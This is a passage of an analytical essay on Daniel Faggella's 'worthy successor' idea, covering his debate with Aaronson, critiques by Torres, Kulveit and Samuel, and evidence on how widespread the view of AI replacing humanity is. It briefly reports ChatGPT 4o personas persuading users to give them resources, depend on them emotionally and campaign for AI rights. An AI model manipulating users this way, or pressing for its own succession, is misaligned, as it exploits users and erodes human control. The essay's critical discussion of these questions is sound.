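The most serious difficulty, raised in Faggella's conversation with Aaronson, is whether people could tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one. By Aaronson's account, they disagreed mainly about whether morality has any universal truths. Faggella kept saying that a future AGI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail, and that people need to accept this. Aaronson replied that something like the Golden Rule might be a moral universal that all thriving civilisations would agree on, just as they would agree that five is prime. In the comments he said only that this possibility should be considered, and pointed out that complex numbers may be part of the basic structure of reality even though humans are the only animals known to understand them.

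Aaronson then considered the possibility that he is wrong and our descendants' morality will be utterly alien. In that case, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future and would rather enjoy life while he can. He won't morally judge something that he cannot, by assumption, understand. This is awkward for Faggella, who wants people to make such a judgement gladly.

Faggella replied under the post that he suspected minds thousands of times beyond our own would have many incomprehensible ways of dealing with friends, allies and enemies, and that the Golden Rule was mostly "a mammalian thing". He hoped Aaronson was right that some fundamental moral truth might ensure human wellbeing, but he was "not wildly optimistic about that". This answer makes his position harder to defend. If he is right about the sea snail, people would be handing the future to a being whose idea of the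 good they could not check. Another commenter doubted that such a being's ethics would be incomprehensible to us even in principle, since ethics tries to reduce hard decisions to a few simple principles. If so, people could evaluate a successor, but human judgement would also be less limited than Faggella supposes.

Research published in Forethought's newsletter offers several replies to the fear of an alien future. A handover to AIs that pursue the good only has to beat the alternative, and a future run by humans may be far from ideal. Human values will also change greatly over long periods, so a human future could end up alien to us as well. On many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want after ideal reflection. A bargain could also let present human values govern nearby space while AIs pursue maximal value farther away. These replies help if the AIs do pursue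 the good, but they don't show how to tell whether a particular AI does. The bargain also wouldn't settle every disagreement, since someone who thinks it monstrous to make minds that suffer would still object if it happened in another galaxy.

People's enthusiasm for an AI isn't good evidence that it is worthy, either. Kulveit points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. Few people would want that model to run the future. He expects AI persuasion to improve and warns against mistaking that for progress in moral philosophy. A persuasive enough AI could get people to prefer it gladly even if it were unworthy. Faggella therefore needs people to understand the successor before they welcome it, but he told Aaronson that they probably couldn't understand it.

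## The charge that he makes human replacement respectable

Some critics worry less about Faggella's reasoning than about the effect of promoting its conclusion. They fear that after enough symposia and polite interviews, human replacement may come to seem like one more reasonable opinion about technology. In *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to attempts to "normalize and naturalize anti-humanism" and to treat it as a more enlightened frame of mind. She was describing a general mood, but other critics name Faggella. They place him in a pro-extinction movement, accuse people like him of easing the consciences of AI builders, and warn that the idea is gaining political power.

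### Torres and "pro-extinctionism"

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, starts from a New York Times interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes, then said he wanted technology to transform people's hearts, minds and bodies. Torres compares this with twentieth-century eugenics. The older eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, while transhumanists like Thiel apparently want a new species to replace all humans.

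Thiel would still keep a body. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the wish to give up biology altogether, either by uploading human minds to computers or by building separate AIs that replace us. Torres argues that uploading would not save anyone, because someone could copy an uploaded mind but a self can't exist twice. If one copy died, the same person would be both alive and dead. If that is right, uploading everyone would end humanity just as replacing us with separate AIs would. People who think survival requires only that memories and character continue would reject this argument. The dispute matters little for Faggella, since his successor need not be an uploaded human.

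In the essay, Torres places Faggella among those who would build separate AIs, citing the San Francisco symposium and quoting a version of Faggella's definition in which people would gladly prefer that the successor "control the government". Torres also quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who goes further. Shiller argues that resources are finite, that artificial creatures could one day use them better than humans, and that people should then "engineer our extinction". Faggella predicts that humanity will fade out, but he has not asked anyone to bring that about.

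Torres then distinguishes two kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Torres argues that many people who say they want to prevent human extinction only want to prevent the final kind, and that they hide this by counting posthumans as "humanity". Faggella would presumably regard final extinction as a catastrophe, because nothing would be left to carry the flame, but he seems fairly relaxed about terminal extinction. Torres's label therefore fits him reasonably well, but the accusation of trickery does not. He calls his successor posthuman and tells audiences that humans will probably lose their place.

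The label fits some of the others less well. Torres includes Yudkowsky because he once said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. In practice, Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects the technology to wipe out humanity. Because the label covers both him and Faggella, readers can't infer much from it about what either man would do.

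Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, makes a similar complaint about the acronym that Torres coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These range from a wish to fill space with posthuman minds to a community that tries to do good more efficiently. Brennan grants that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that are easy to overlook, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagree completely about whether to pause AI, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Brennan also finds little extreme behaviour behind the label, since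 Torres's examples include fundraising and advising people on how to talk to journalists, which all social movements do.

Brennan's essay isn't about Faggella, and its objection helps him less than it helps most people, because readers don't have to infer his views from those of his associates. But the objection weakens Torres's claim that pro-extinctionism is close to the mainstream. Torres reaches that conclusion by counting Thiel, Altman, Page, Yudkowsky and Faggella together, and the count is much smaller if they share only some premises. Those premises may still help explain why Faggella gets a polite hearing. Someone who already thinks that human minds aren't special and that intelligence should fill the galaxy only has to accept that humans needn't be in charge of it to reach his view.

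### Moral cover for AI builders

Kulveit asks why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which he published in October 2025, begins with the people who make AI more capable. Most of them know the basic argument that AI is dangerous because humans would struggle to control much more powerful minds, but they speed up the work anyway. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so these people feel a conflict between what they know and what they do. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort, such as sadness at becoming obsolete and the clash between warnings about AI and the usually reliable belief that technology makes life better.

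Kulveit thinks people readily adopt ideas that reduce this kind of conflict. The ideal story for an AI builder would make the builder a hero, put the work on the right side of history and promise a good future. People seldom invent such a story from nothing, so he looks at ideas already in circulation. He lists Faggella's "dumb apes" tweet among those that make the loss of humanity seem less tragic, and the one about rodents among those that make a successor seem entitled to take over. In Kulveit's view, successionism provides "moral cover for what would otherwise be recognized as evil".

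Two tweets are weak evidence about Faggella's whole position, and neither mentions that the successor must be worthy. But they are still relevant to Kulveit's theory, which is about what spreads, because a rude tweet spreads more easily than a list of conditions the successor must meet.

Kulveit himself calls successionism one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. Engineers with troubled consciences can tell themselves that it's better if the good guys build AGI, or that the risk isn't so high, without giving up on the human race. Faggella's standard also makes an awkward excuse, because an engineer who took it seriously would have to ask whether the system now in training deserved to inherit the future, and would presumably have to stop if it didn't. People who drop the standard can take comfort more easily, like the AI company researcher on the New York balcony who was content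 for the human spirit to live on in training data.

Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people who are closest to AGI, both in time and in their social circles. Vallor instead traces anti-humanism to loneliness, exhaustion and the breakdown of institutions, which have left people with little faith in one another. If she is right, the idea should appeal well beyond the AI industry. Neither theory obviously explains Faggella, who doesn't build frontier AI and who told Wright that positive psychology had led him to AI research.

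The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied under Kulveit's post that it is bad form to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral account of how systems of ideas spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and then an explanation of why people believe it. He also thought that Kulveit could have written much the same post about AI safety, and described the method as a new weapon for the safety side. In such a post, Kulveit could have pointed out that people who believe AI may kill everyone also get to be heroes. Another reader mentioned the suggestion that they enjoy feeling that they have a secret, high-stakes insight.

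Kulveit conceded that he could have used several examples, and said he had somewhat similar concerns about how ideas about AI doom spread. He defended using a case study, saying that readers get confused without one. He also argued that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes, so good arguments probably don't explain why those views spread. Shiller is an exception, but the point is reasonable.

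Ngo's complaint about the order is important because calling the idea "moral cover" assumes that there is something wrong to cover. If a worthy successor would be better than continued human rule, engineers would be entitled to take comfort from working towards one. The charge therefore depends on the objections to Faggella's argument, and Kulveit leaves his own objections, including those about consent and irreversibility, to an appendix. Without them, the charge is a weaker but still useful warning that people, including AI safety researchers, should be more suspicious of a conclusion when they badly want it to be true.

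### How much influence the idea has

Samuel makes the strongest claims about successionism's influence, writing in Vox that it is not a fringe view and is "becoming highly influential". She points to the AI company and think tank staff at the New York symposium. She also names prominent admirers of e/acc. Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media bio and invested in Verdon's computer company. Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me".

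This is decent evidence that powerful people like e/acc. It is much weaker evidence that they want machines to replace humanity, since Altman's post is a boast about speed and Tan may have thought that Verdon's computers would sell. It is weaker still as evidence about Faggella, who disagrees with Verdon about racing and regulation. The people who provide the links to the Trump administration that worry Samuel are technology investors, not Faggella.

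The evidence about Faggella's own influence is mostly who came to his events, how they reacted and what a few of them said afterwards. Attendance shows that people with serious jobs were curious, but not that they agreed with him, since Samuel and Carson also attended. The loud applause for his talk is slightly better evidence of agreement, but audiences also clap for speakers they merely enjoyed. The remarks over drinks are the clearest statements of belief, but they came from a small group who had chosen to spend the evening with the organiser. They are also anonymous, so readers can't find out whether the AI company researcher has any say over what his employer builds.

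Carson's dissent also complicates the charge, because an experienced official opposed succession from Faggella's own stage. The Trajectory's *Brad Carson* introduces him as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Acting Under Secretary of Defense. Faggella remarked that Carson would probably be outnumbered only in that room, which supports Samuel's account of the audience but suggests that few people elsewhere favor succession. Samuel also expects the average person to find the group's answers repugnant.

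On 24 October 2025, about a month after the symposium, The Trajectory released its interview with Carson, which runs for more than an hour. By taking part, Carson made a roomful of sympathisers listen to the opposite case, though a critic could say he also made Faggella's project look more respectable.

Nobody seems to have published a proper survey of how many AI researchers or members of the public think AI should replace humanity. An informal poll on X about anti-human attitudes among effective accelerationists drew 253 responses, but only about 33 were from effective accelerationists. Personal impressions conflict. Torres writes that replacing people with separate AIs has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, thinks a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI. Torres quotes the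 virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier as saying he meets many people who hold the view. According to Futurism, however, Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that their number was small but that they held "stations of great influence".

The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on the beliefs of people building AI, told Qureshi (2026) that the motives she found included fear of a "permanent underclass", genuine optimism and a belief in building humanity's worthy successor. One man worried less about what would happen to humans after AGI than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. Sun said she didn't think this belief was common in the AI labs, but that it made policy and safety discussions very hard to move forward.

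Lanier and Sun's version, in which the believers are few but well placed, seems the most plausible. If it is right, a handful of executives could matter more than thousands of sympathisers. But it would still need evidence of what those few have done with their influence, and so far no law, company policy or funding decision seems to trace back to Faggella's events.

### Faggella's defence of open discussion

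Faggella's main defence is his claim that people at the big labs expect AGI to end humanity but have incentives not to discuss it. If he is right, silence mostly protects the labs, since the public can't object to a future that nobody will describe, and open discussion helps opponents as much as believers. This defence has some merit, since Torres, Kulveit and Samuel all rely on things Faggella has said or written openly, and they would have had less to criticise if he had been as discreet as he says the labs are.

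His claim about the labs is harder to accept as it stands. Tangermann, in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, notes that Elon Musk has said unregulated AI could be civilisation's biggest risk, and that Altman has warned about inequality and mass surveillance. These warnings fall well short of saying that AGI will probably end humanity. Incentives might explain the gap, but a simpler possible explanation is that many people at the labs don't believe it.

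Faggella also told Wired that his project was "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything". This fits his earlier call for a global authority to prevent reckless development, and it is a fair answer to anyone who confuses him with Verdon. It doesn't answer Torres, Kulveit or Samuel, who object to the outcome he wants more than to the speed of reaching it. Before the San Francisco event, he had told Wired's reporter that the event would focus on the posthuman transition, not on AGI that remains humanity's tool forever.

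These three critics mainly dispute whether succession is desirable, and none of them asks people to stop discussing it. Samuel thinks people have to face the question of what humanity should become, and she wants a new humanism to compete with the successionists' answer. Kulveit calls for "smart, viable pro-human ideologies" and warns against flatly denying that AIs could matter morally.

The record is mixed on whether Faggella's own discussion is open. In one run of 25 consecutive episodes of The Trajectory, 15 belong to the Worthy Successor series and nine to the series on governance and on US–China relations, whose guests included people from the RAND Corporation and a United Nations centre. He has given airtime to people who fear AI, but Russell and Ord appeared in the governance series, not the one about successors. In the notes to an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist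 known for his very high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, Faggella wrote that everyone had heard the arguments about that risk and that the two of them would talk about something else. The podcast's standing description includes the question of "how we should define and create a worthy successor" but not whether anyone should, so a guest who thinks no one should has to begin by rejecting the question.

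Faggella does not seem to have replied directly to Torres, Kulveit or Samuel, or to Wired's article after it appeared. He is willing to argue with critics, as he did under Aaronson's post. He probably came closest to Kulveit's subject in the subscriber segment with Wright on how AI moguls rationalise their race. He may well agree with Kulveit that people building AGI tell themselves convenient stories, but he doesn't seem to have said whether "worthy successor" could become one of them.
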